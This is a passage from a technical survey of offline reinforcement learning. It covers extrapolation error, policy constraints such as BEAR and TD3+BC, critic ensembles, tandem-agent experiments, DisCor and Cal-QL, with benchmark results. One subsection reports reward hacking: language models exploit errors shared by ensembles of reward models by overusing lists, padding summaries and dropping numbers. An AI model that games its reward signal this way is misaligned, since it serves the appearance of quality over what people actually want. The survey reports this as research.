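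Choosing ε involves a tradeoff, which Kumar and colleagues express as a bound on the final error. Allowing more policies makes the constraint less likely to exclude the best one, but also lets the agent rely on states and actions that the data cover poorly.

In practice, BEAR doesn't know the behavior policy's probabilities, so it compares samples of actions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a similarity function k that is high for actions close together,

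MMD² = (average k within the data's actions) + (average k within the policy's actions) − 2 × (average k between the two)

The actor maximizes the lowest of several critics' estimates while keeping the MMD below 0.05. The MMD is an odd choice for this purpose because, with the usual similarity functions, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses it for that reason, to make a newer kind of policy match a whole distribution. Kumar and colleagues rely on the MMD being less sensitive when it is computed from small samples. In their simulations, an MMD computed from a few actions was about the same whether those actions came from the behavior policy or uniformly from its support. Four or five samples worked best.

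The BEAR experiments used simulated robots and three kinds of data. On a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat both BCQ and unconstrained TD3 by large margins, while BCQ often did no better than cloning. Replacing the MMD with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, lowered the returns on these data. On random data, even TD3 often did well, which fits the theory because a random policy tries every action. On data from an optimal policy, TD3 failed and BEAR matched the policy that had collected the data.

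BEAR's success didn't extend to harder benchmarks. In the D4RL results that Kostrikov and colleagues list, it scored 0 on all three datasets of a robot arm working in a kitchen, while behavioral cloning scored 154.5 in total. On eight robotic-hand datasets, the totals were 25.1 for BEAR, 104.5 for cloning and 118.1 for IQL.

### TD3+BC

TD3+BC leaves TD3's critic unchanged and adds one term to the actor's objective. As *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines it, the actor π maximizes the average over the dataset of

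λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action recorded in s. The coefficient λ is α divided by the average absolute Q-value, with α = 2.5. Without this division, multiplying all rewards by ten would make the critic ten times as influential relative to the imitation term.

The imitation term pulls the actor toward the recorded action more strongly as the distance between them grows, but it doesn't cap that distance. Suppose the average absolute Q-value is 100, so λ is 0.025, and the critic's estimate rises by 20 per unit of torque. The actor settles where twice its distance from the recorded action equals 0.025 × 20, so the distance is 0.25. If an error in the critic tripled the slope, the distance would triple to 0.75.

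The term also doesn't guarantee that the actor stays within the support. In an earlier example, the torques recorded in one state were −0.6, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The squared error is smallest at their average, −0.2, which was never recorded in that state.

Despite this, the method works well on the standard robots. Over 15 datasets, its scores totaled 979.3, compared with 764.3 for CQL and 595.3 for cloning. Training took 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. Removing the imitation term ruined performance except on some of the random datasets. Setting α to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but values of 1 and 4 lowered scores on a few tasks.

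However, the trained policies were unreliable. The worst of ten test episodes often scored far below the average, which didn't happen with TD3 agents trained online. CQL and the other offline methods tested had the same problem, which the paper tentatively attributes to poor generalization to unrecorded states. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and extends it with design choices from later work.

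Kostrikov and colleagues compared these methods on newer versions of the robot datasets and on AntMaze. The table shows total scores. "One-step" is a method that learns the behavior policy's values and uses them to improve the policy once.

| Method | Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| One-step | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
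| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On the three robots, the four methods that use values scored almost the same. Many of these datasets contain near-optimal episodes, so an agent can do well by picking those out. The larger AntMaze datasets contain few or none, so the agent has to join parts of different routes. IQL did this best, but scored only 39.6 and 47.5 on the two large-maze datasets.

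### Is the value function still the bottleneck?

Researchers had usually blamed such shortfalls on inaccurate values. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this with 15,488 training runs in eight environments. They used methods that learn values without involving a policy, so they could combine any value function with any way of extracting a policy from it. They also varied the amount of data for each stage separately. If more data for the value function doesn't help but more data for the policy does, the policy is the bottleneck.

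In most environments, the policy extraction method mattered more than the value-learning method. AWR, the weighted cloning that IQL uses, did worst overall. Training the actor as in TD3+BC, with the critic's gradient and an imitation term, did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On data from a walking robot that had explored at random, this method scored 191 and AWR scored 99 with the same IQL critic.

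Park and colleagues give three reasons. AWR can only average recorded actions, so it can't move past them even if the critic's value estimate rises beyond them. A few transitions can also dominate its training, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e². And because every weight is positive, a large network can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, and end up close to plain behavior cloning.

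The exception was the large AntMaze, where every extraction method scored 0 with offline SARSA's values and between 12 and 24 with IQL's. The study also compares existing value-learning methods with each other, not with exact values. All of these methods already avoid unseen actions in their targets, so the study provides little evidence about methods whose values can explode. It found that once the targets avoid unseen actions, the next big gain often comes from using the critic better.

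Park and colleagues then looked at how the policies behaved in unfamiliar states. They continued training IQL agents online in six tasks and measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, this error hardly changed on recorded states and fell only on states that the agents reached themselves. The error on the states they reached was the best predictor of performance. The offline agents had apparently learned about as much as they could on the recorded states, and they lost most of their reward in other states.

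Data with wider coverage helped, even when it came from noisier and therefore worse behavior. So did a small correction while the agent was running, which shifted each action a little in the direction that raised the critic's estimate:

a ← a + β∇Q(s, a)

where ∇Q is the slope of the estimate with respect to the action and β sets the size of the step. This improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested.

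### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

More data of the right kind should fix poor coverage, but it doesn't fix everything. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, for each of four very hard simulated tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm. They checked that the data covered what the agent needed and excluded test goals that might require it to generalize beyond the data. This removed most of the usual opportunity for extrapolation error.

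Even so, none of the four standard methods tested, including IQL and cloning, solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the number of backups between the goal and the start. To isolate it, they built a task like a combination lock, with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all states and actions evenly. The researchers compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

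The task has no discounting, so old errors don't shrink. If every backup adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total error after 4,096 backups is about 410. With 64-step targets, covering the same distance takes only 64 backups, and the total error is 6.4.

Longer targets also helped on several of the hard tasks. Others also required a shorter policy horizon, which the researchers achieved by splitting the work between two policies. In their method, SHARSA, a cloned policy proposes several subgoals, a value function picks the best, and another cloned policy takes actions to reach it. A variant of SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all. A drawback of longer targets is that they assume the recorded behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches.

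### Optimizing actions against the critic at run time

IQL keeps unseen actions out of training but does not correct the critic's estimates of them. This hardly matters with weighted cloning, because the agent never uses those estimates, but it does when someone uses the critic to search for better actions while the agent is running.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this with flow policies in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. A flow policy turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps, ten in these experiments. The researchers trained the policy by cloning and the critic with IQL, then used the critic's slope to steer each step toward actions with higher values.

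The critic is trained only on finished actions, so the obvious method, computing its slope at the half-finished action, can query it where it has no data. If actions range from −1 to 1, about a third of the initial noise values lie outside that range.

Steering by these slopes produced final actions with higher predicted values than any other method tested, including sampling many actions and keeping the best, as BCQ does. These actions were also the furthest from the dataset, and they worked less well, with an average success rate of about 44% over 20 robot-arm tasks.

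Zhou and colleagues' own method, QGF, estimates the final action by extending the policy's current direction of movement from the half-finished action to the end, then computes the critic's slope there. The predicted values were lower, but the success rate rose to about 53%. However, the two methods tied in one of the four environments, and in a separate set of goal-reaching tasks, computing the slope at the half-finished action worked better on the easiest task.

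Giving the critic more influence in QGF improved results in most environments up to a point, after which the actions left the range of the data and performance fell. Another method in the comparison finished generating the action and then moved it several steps up the critic's slope, much like the correction that Park and colleagues had found useful. It succeeded only about 12% of the time, although tuning had selected the smallest available step size in every environment. Zhou and colleagues had chosen robot-arm tasks because data for these tasks usually cover fewer states and actions. This narrower coverage may be why the correction helped so much less here, but the cloned policy it started from may also have been weak.

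The critic's quality mattered more than the cloned policy's. Training the policy on a quarter of the data made little difference, but training the critic on a quarter hurt performance on some tasks. QGF also did much better with a critic trained on a learned policy's actions instead of only on recorded ones. That critic had therefore been trained on more of the actions that the search might propose. But it also averaged ten networks, while the IQL critic took the lower of two, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

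## Ensembles: does disagreement reveal unreliable values?

When critics assign different values to the same action, at least one must be wrong. Differences among several trained critics could therefore help identify unreliable values without a model of the behavior policy, but they would not reveal a wrong value that all the critics share.

An ensemble is a set of N critics with the same design and the same data but different random starting weights. At a recorded state-action pair, training pulls all N estimates toward a target. At a pair without data, nothing pulls them together, so they depend on the starting weights and usually differ. A pessimistic agent replaces Q(s, a) with one of two lower estimates:

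Minimum: the lowest of Q₁(s, a), …, Q_N(s, a)
Lower confidence bound: mean of the N estimates − β × their standard deviation

The two are closely related. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. The figure is 1.54 for ten critics, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500, so adding critics makes the minimum more pessimistic, but more and more slowly. (An agent that is still exploring can add the spread instead of subtracting it.)

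Suppose four critics score three actions in one state, and β = 1.

| Action | True value | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 | 9.8, 9.9, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 9.84 |
| Untried A | 0 | 3, 7, 14, 20 | 11 | 6.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Untried B | 0 | 13.8, 13.9, 14.1, 14.2 | 14 | 0.16 | 13.8 | 13.84 |

An agent using the mean would prefer A to the recorded action. Both lower estimates correct that ranking, but they are still above A's true value. Neither helps with B, because the critics all make the same mistake. A larger β would not help either, because it subtracts the same amount from B as from the recorded action.

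*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) splits the error of an ensemble's average into a systematic bias and random noise from initialization and training. Disagreement measures only the noise. *CARE-VI* (2026) points out that it cannot represent an error that the critics share. How useful ensembles are therefore depends on how often real errors vary between critics rather than being shared.

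### SAC-N and EDAC

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested the simplest version in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Soft actor-critic normally takes the lower of two critics' estimates, both in its targets and when it trains the actor. They changed only the number of critics, from two to N. The resulting method, SAC-N, has no constraint on the policy and no explicit penalty on unseen actions.

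With ten critics on HalfCheetah data, the lowest value estimate was much further below the mean for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training, so the spread did distinguish unfamiliar actions from familiar ones. But the number of critics needed for good results varied greatly between robots. The table gives the numbers used on six datasets per robot, along with those for EDAC, an improved version.

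| Robot | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 20 (100 on expert data) | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |

SAC-N used 500 critics on Hopper's medium data, which come from a single policy, though five or fewer would have been enough on the more varied replay-buffer data. This may explain why an ensemble of 20 still overestimated Hopper's values by 885,000 in the CQL experiments.

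An and colleagues traced the need for large ensembles to similarity between the critics' slopes. Suppose four critics all give a recorded torque a value of 10, and their estimates rise by 19, 20, 20 and 21 per unit of torque. At a torque 0.5 higher, they predict 19.5, 20, 20 and 20.5. The minimum is almost twice the recorded action's value, and the spread is too small to indicate a possible error. If the slopes were −20, −5, 5 and 20, the estimates would be 0, 7.5, 12.5 and 20, and the minimum would be 0.

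With several torques, the critics may disagree in one direction and agree in another. For a step of length k in direction w, the variance of their estimates is approximately

k² wᵀ Var(∇Q) w

where Var(∇Q) is the variance matrix of the critics' gradients with respect to the action. An and colleagues scale the gradients to length 1 and measure how closely two of them align by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way. If every pair has a similarity of at least 1 − ε, they prove that there is a direction in which the variance is at most k²ε/d, where d is the number of torques. Hopper has three torques, so with ε = 0.03 the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.1k. Even the lowest of 500 critics would be only about 0.3k below the mean, while the values themselves could have risen by up to k.

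Such alignment is unsurprising in ReLU critics trained on the same data, given their nearly straight-line extrapolation.

EDAC, short for Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic, counters this by adding a term to the critics' loss at recorded state-action pairs:

η/(N − 1) × Σ ∇Qᵢ · ∇Qⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of different critics, and η sets the term's weight. Minimizing the term makes the gradients point in more different directions, while the ordinary loss keeps the values at the recorded actions close to their targets. Ideally, training would increase the variance in the direction where the critics agree most. That takes a lot of computation, so EDAC increases the total variance over all directions instead.

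Simply rewarding disagreement among the critics does not work. An and colleagues tried increasing the variance of the critics' estimates at recorded actions on Walker2d expert data. With a small weight, the values exploded. With larger weights, the values fell far too low, and returns were 20 and 368, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the largest weight, the standard deviation of the estimates was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones. EDAC distinguished the two much more clearly, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 10.5.

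Over the 18 robot datasets, SAC with two critics averaged 16.2, CQL 73.7, SAC-N 84.5 and EDAC 85.2. On Hopper's medium data, the scores in the same order were 0.8, 61.9, 100.3 and 101.6. EDAC and SAC-N scored almost the same on these robots, so EDAC's main advantage there was its smaller ensemble. Its diversity term mattered more on 5,000 transitions of human demonstrations with a robotic hand and a pen, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC 52.1.

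Increasing the number of critics in CQL to 100 lowered its score on Hopper's medium data from 61.9 to 43.7, probably because CQL was already pessimistic enough. SAC-N and EDAC also chose a wider range of actions than CQL did, so they benefited from restricting unfamiliar actions less.

These scores depend on settings that An and colleagues tuned for the tasks. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement varies across tasks. Someone with only a dataset would have no obvious way to know whether they need ten critics or 500.

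### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics toward the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this common practice undermines the ensemble. They compare two ways of computing the target:

Shared: r + γ(mean of Qⱼ(s′, a′) − their standard deviation), the same for every critic
Independent: r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), different for each critic i

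With independent targets, the agent subtracts the standard deviation only when it uses the finished estimates to train the actor.

Suppose a recorded transition with a reward of 1 leads to a state where three critics score the next action at 5, 10 and 15. With γ = 0.9, their independent targets are 5.5, 10 and 14.5. The critics will continue to disagree about the recorded action, which is appropriate because nobody knows what follows it. If they all use the lowest score instead, every target is 5.5. This target is cautious, but it trains the critics to agree, so their spread no longer reflects doubt about later steps. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that diversity can collapse when critics share targets.

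Sharing a target among the critics can even make the final estimate optimistic. Suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 for state-action pair A and 4 for pair B. A shared target lowers the value passed back from B by 4. In a neural network, lowering one value can raise another, so suppose that each unit subtracted at B raises A's value by 0.5 after discounting. B's penalty then raises A's value by 2, while A's own penalty lowers it by only 1, so A's value ends up 1 higher than it would be with no pessimism.

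With independent targets, each critic passes back its own error from B, and the agent takes the standard deviation of the combined result. If the errors at A and B are unrelated, this standard deviation is √(1² + (0.5 × 4)²), or about 2.2. Because a standard deviation cannot be negative, the penalty can never become a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version of this result for infinitely wide networks.

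They also simulated 1,000 small problems with linear critics and random states, actions and rewards. In 221 of them, shared targets gave at least one state-action pair a bonus instead of a penalty. The effect therefore does not require a carefully designed counterexample, but these simulations do not show how common it is in practical tasks.

Their own method, MSG, trains each critic on independent targets and typically subtracts four or eight standard deviations. It can also include a penalty like CQL's. The table below compares MSG with earlier methods on AntMaze.

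| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 critics, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

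The evidence from the simpler robot tasks is mixed. With four critics, sharing the minimum worked as well as MSG. With 64, it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, although An and colleagues had obtained excellent Hopper scores by sharing the minimum of several hundred critics. The two groups used different training procedures, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. *RE-SAC* (2026) compared estimates with actual returns and measured the error that would remain if one could always pick the best critic. Shared minimum targets gave the lowest error in three of four environments, though in a single training run. A version with more independent targets made the critics more diverse but each one somewhat less accurate. Independence seems to matter most on long tasks such as AntMaze, where uncertainty about late steps has to propagate back to early ones.

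Training with 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. To reduce computation, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs in which the critics share most of their weights, but these failed on AntMaze with most settings.

Even independent critics were unreliable on narrow data. MSG sometimes needed its CQL-style penalty when the dataset contained only expert behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of poor actions in the data, without which an ensemble can't predict a realistic range of values for them. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an ensemble was also overconfident outside the support of Hopper expert data.

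### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Experiments with language models show how errors persist even when ensemble members train separately. A reward model scores a complete response by predicting how much human raters would like it. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates, just as an actor's training favors overrated actions.

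Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 resulting models were almost equally accurate on preferences like those in their training data. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

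The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used the average score to pick summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference, so the improvement came mostly from averaging out individual errors.

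The ensembles did not stop language models from exploiting errors that all five members shared:

- When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. Human raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries.
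- Training for factual accuracy produced very short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave the reward models less to mark as false.

These errors are like the one on action B. The members had all learned from the same preferences and overrated the same features far beyond the range of the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors, but if its members share a bias, the language model converges to behavior that suits the bias.

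### When disagreement predicts error

Disagreement between ensemble members is most useful for ranking actions close to varied data, where the main problem is that a particular action is missing from the data. It is a poor measure of the size of an error, and it can miss errors that come from architecture or data that the members share, or from a change in the environment.

Much of the recent evidence comes from world models, which predict the next state instead of a value, so it applies to critics only by analogy. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the members ranked the errors correctly, but the errors were larger than the disagreement implied, even for predictions one step ahead. The released code also fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member, so disagreement did not grow with the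 error over longer predictions. Letting each member continue from its own predictions partly fixed this, much as independent targets preserve disagreement among critics.

Some researchers use disagreement only for ranking. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the gap between two value estimates to help choose among treatments, but does not treat that gap as a calibrated uncertainty or a probability of clinical safety. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) penalize actions on which critics that estimate future safety costs disagree. They warn that disagreement can also result from unstable training, and that agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct.

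In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) examined what happens when the environment changes. They trained three networks to predict camera features as a simulated robot pushed a block, and compared the predicted block positions with the true ones. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead under normal conditions, but only 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. *Biased Dreams* (2026) also found, in another type of world model, that disagreement became a poor indicator of accumulated error over long predictions, which led to overestimated rewards.

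When Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its previous size, while disagreement fell by 23%. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change they tried.

Friction had never varied in the training data, so the networks could nearly always predict what came next from the current image and the robot's action, and they had not learned to use the block's own motion. Removing that motion from the input barely worsened their predictions, even on the slippery floor, where they needed it. Different starting weights would not have helped, because no member was using the evidence that the floor had changed. The study covers one task and three lightly trained networks, but the fully trained original model was also insensitive to motion.

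The slippery floor did double one signal, the difference between the predicted and actual next observations, but an agent can measure that difference only after acting.

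## Two agents on the same data: why acting corrects overestimated values

An agent that acts on an overestimated value collects evidence that the value is wrong. In the first section's example, the network scored an untried action at 14, although its true value was 0, and correctly scored a familiar action at 10. An agent that is still collecting data will take the untried action and receive nothing. If the next update moves the untried action's estimate halfway to the result, the estimate falls to 7, and the agent returns to the familiar action. The estimate is still 7 too high, but it no longer affects the agent's choices or the maximum in the target.

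Underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose a third action is worth 12 but has a score of 5. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will never try it. Many agents therefore follow an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the highest-scoring (greedy) action otherwise. With ε = 0.04 and four actions, the agent picks any particular action at random on 1% of its visits to a state. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) summarizes the loop as exploitation correcting overestimates and exploration correcting underestimates.

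An offline agent cannot correct overestimated values by acting. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) states that such an agent can become "increasingly deluded".

### The tandem experiments

In the concurrent Hopper experiment, an offline agent had failed on the same data its partner learned from. Ostrovski and colleagues studied this effect in 57 Atari games with pairs of agents that used double Q-learning. The active agent played and filled a replay buffer with its latest million transitions. The passive agent never contributed data, but it trained on the same batches in the same order. Their networks differed only in their random starting weights. Training lasted 200 million steps, and the researchers tested both agents in the game after every million.

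The two-agent setup is based on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

The passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for their partners. The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but agreed less on the values of other actions. After 100 million steps, their greedy choices differed on average in more than 75% of the recorded states. Some of these differences must be harmless, because in many game states several actions are about equally good. But in about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

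### The test with identical targets

Growing overestimates suggest that bootstrapping is to blame, since the passive agent computes its targets from its own unreliable values. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this on four games by computing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks:

r + γQ_A(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the active network scores highest in s′, and Q_A is the older copy of that network, which double Q-learning uses to evaluate it. Both agents now trained toward exactly the same numbers.

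The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its scores improved only a little. It still learned effectively only in the easiest games, such as Pong.

Each target concerns only the action that the active agent took. Suppose both networks learn that this action is worth 10. That update doesn't determine the value of an action the active agent rarely takes, so the passive network might overestimate it at 10.5. This small error is enough to make the passive agent choose the rarely taken action. The active network makes similar errors, but its agent then tries the overestimated action, and training on the result corrects the estimate.

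In another test, the researchers trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those not taken. The gap in scores shrank greatly, and in some games it closed completely. The passive network could therefore represent much better values than it usually learned, but the usual training data did not determine them.

### Random behavior, larger buffers and frozen agents

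When the active agent used a higher ε, and so acted randomly more often, the passive agent's score was closer to its partner's. A lower ε widened the gap. This is the expected result if the problem is missing evidence about other actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference when tested with a version of Atari that sometimes ignores the agent's action and repeats the previous one, which adds few new actions to the data.

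A larger replay buffer helped the passive agent somewhat, but seemed mostly to delay the failure. More training on the same data made the agent worse, so too little training does not explain the failure.

In the "forked" version of the experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of an agent that had already trained for some time. The researchers then froze the original and trained only the copy, in one of two ways:

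- With a fixed policy, the frozen agent kept playing and supplied an endless stream of new data. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.
- With a fixed buffer, the copy trained on the last million transitions from before the split. Its performance collapsed more slowly, probably because those transitions came from many successive versions of the policy.

The copy started with a good policy and trained on data from that policy, but it still got worse. A higher ε in the frozen agent again helped.

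To check whether the maximum in Q-learning's targets caused the collapse, Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the fixed-policy experiment with SARSA and then with regression on the recorded returns, which involves no bootstrapping. The regression fitted the returns well, but the agent still collapsed when it chose actions by the estimated values, because the estimates for some rarely taken actions were too high.

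On small control tasks, wider networks tended to reduce the gap between the agents, and deeper ones tended to increase it. In Atari, when the passive agent used the active agent's first four layers and trained only the last one, it performed as well as the active agent.

### Is bootstrapping the cause?

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping has "an amplifying, rather than causal role". They attribute the failure to a network that generalizes wrongly to actions its fixed data cover poorly. Small errors in the values change how the agent acts when it runs, which leads it to unfamiliar states. This differs from the deadly triad, where bootstrapping makes values drift during training.

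Other researchers emphasize bootstrapping. In the paper that introduced BEAR, Kumar and colleagues identify bootstrapping from actions outside the data as a key source of instability. Gulcehre and colleagues describe a feedback loop similar to what Yue and colleagues call self-excitation.

The two accounts mostly explain different things. The regression experiment shows that an agent can fail without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping explains why values grew into the millions on some robot tasks, growth that regression on fixed returns can't produce.

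Gulcehre and colleagues' own method fits this reading. It learns the behavior policy's values with SARSA and chooses the highest-valued action only during deployment. Training therefore avoids bootstrapping from untried actions, and the method worked well on their varied Atari data. But an untried action can still have the highest estimated value during deployment, so they added a penalty to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above all others.

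### How much of its own data does an agent need?

In another tandem experiment, both agents played and kept separate buffers, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of data from both buffers. The gap between the agents became much smaller when 10% to 20% of that data was the passive agent's own, and it disappeared when half was.

However, a small share isn't always enough. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) let the passive agent play 10% of the episodes in 55 Atari games. Both agents trained on the same data, and the passive one still did significantly worse.

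This matters for a popular exploration method in which several agents take turns playing and share their data. With ten agents, each generates only 10% of the data it learns from. In most of the games, the individual agents did worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data. Letting the ten vote on each action often made up for the loss.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Across 31 tasks, agents trained on another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that had collected it. The offline agents' policies learned to exploit errors in the model, and the data contained nothing to correct those errors. In one maze, the offline agents sometimes returned to states like those in their training data, but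 their poor policies soon led them away again.

Adding 10% of an agent's own data at regular intervals restored its performance. Collecting data only when the model's errors on test episodes were unusually large did about as well with less than 6%. That figure excludes the test episodes, which are run four at a time every 5,000 steps, or 800 in a million-step run.

Data from broad exploration also helped the offline agents, although exploring without regard to the task worked poorly on hard tasks. Training only on the later, more expert half of the data made the results worse.

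### DisCor: when acting does not correct the error

After the agent tries an action, the target for that action still includes an estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the action scored at 14 gives no reward and leads to a state that the network scores at 20, when both are really worth 0. The target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so trying the action raises its estimate. That estimate will fall only after the agent has corrected the value of the later state.

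In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the correction of value estimates through acting "corrective feedback" and show that Q-learning agents can lack it even while they collect their own data. They illustrate this with a seven-state tree. Each episode starts at the top, each of two actions leads down one branch, and only the four bottom states give rewards. A random policy visits the top state in every episode but each bottom state in only a quarter of them. The network therefore trains most on the state whose targets depend on everything below it. Since the network also treats some states as alike, a wrong update at the top can corrupt a correct value lower down.

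They prove that in one family of environments, Q-learning on such data either never finds the correct values or needs a number of updates at least proportional to γ⁻ᴴ, where H sets the size of the environment. At γ = 0.9, γ⁻ᴴ is about 3 for H = 10 and about 38,000 for H = 100. The result holds even though the function they use can represent the correct values almost perfectly.

Kumar and colleagues supplied every possible transition in small test environments to rule out exploration as the problem. The average error in the states the policy visited still rose for long periods, and returns sometimes dropped when the policy was near optimal.

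DisCor, their remedy, gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. A second network estimates the accumulated error Δ of each Q-value, and a transition to s′ gets a weight proportional to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

where a′ is the highest-scoring action in s′ and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 2, a transition with Δ = 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one with Δ = 5. In the tree, training concentrates first on the bottom states, whose targets are just rewards, and then moves up.

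On ten robot-arm tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than ordinary SAC's. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and SAC on three. The benefit was small on standard robot tasks that SAC already solves. A common alternative, which trains more often on transitions with large errors, did poorly on the robot-arm tasks, perhaps because it concentrated on wrong targets. DisCor's weakness is that Δ is itself a bootstrapped estimate from a network.

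### Letting an offline agent act again

When an offline agent starts collecting data, its performance often drops at first, even though it has regained the correction loop. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trace this drop in CQL to values that are too low.

Suppose the offline policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL has pushed its estimated value down to −20. The agent then explores an action worth 2 and learns that value correctly. The worse action now looks much better, so the actor shifts toward it. Performance recovers once new data have raised the other estimates to realistic levels. In a pick-and-place task, the recovery coincided with this rise in the estimates.

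Cal-QL prevents the problem by putting a floor under the penalty. It replaces CQL's lowering term with

E[max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))]

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. Once Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, and the downward pressure stops. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its average value for the learned policy's actions is at least V^μ in every recorded state. In the example, if V^μ is 6, the usual action should keep a value of at least 6, and the action worth 2 no longer looks better. An action worth 8 still might, so the protection is only as good as the reference policy.

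The change takes one line of code, and the recorded returns supply V^μ. The table shows scores before and after training with new data.

| Task | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large, diverse data | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 |
| Robotic hand with pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |

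Cal-QL helped most when the offline data were narrow. With diverse data in a medium-sized maze, CQL's values were already above the floor almost everywhere, and the two methods performed similarly.

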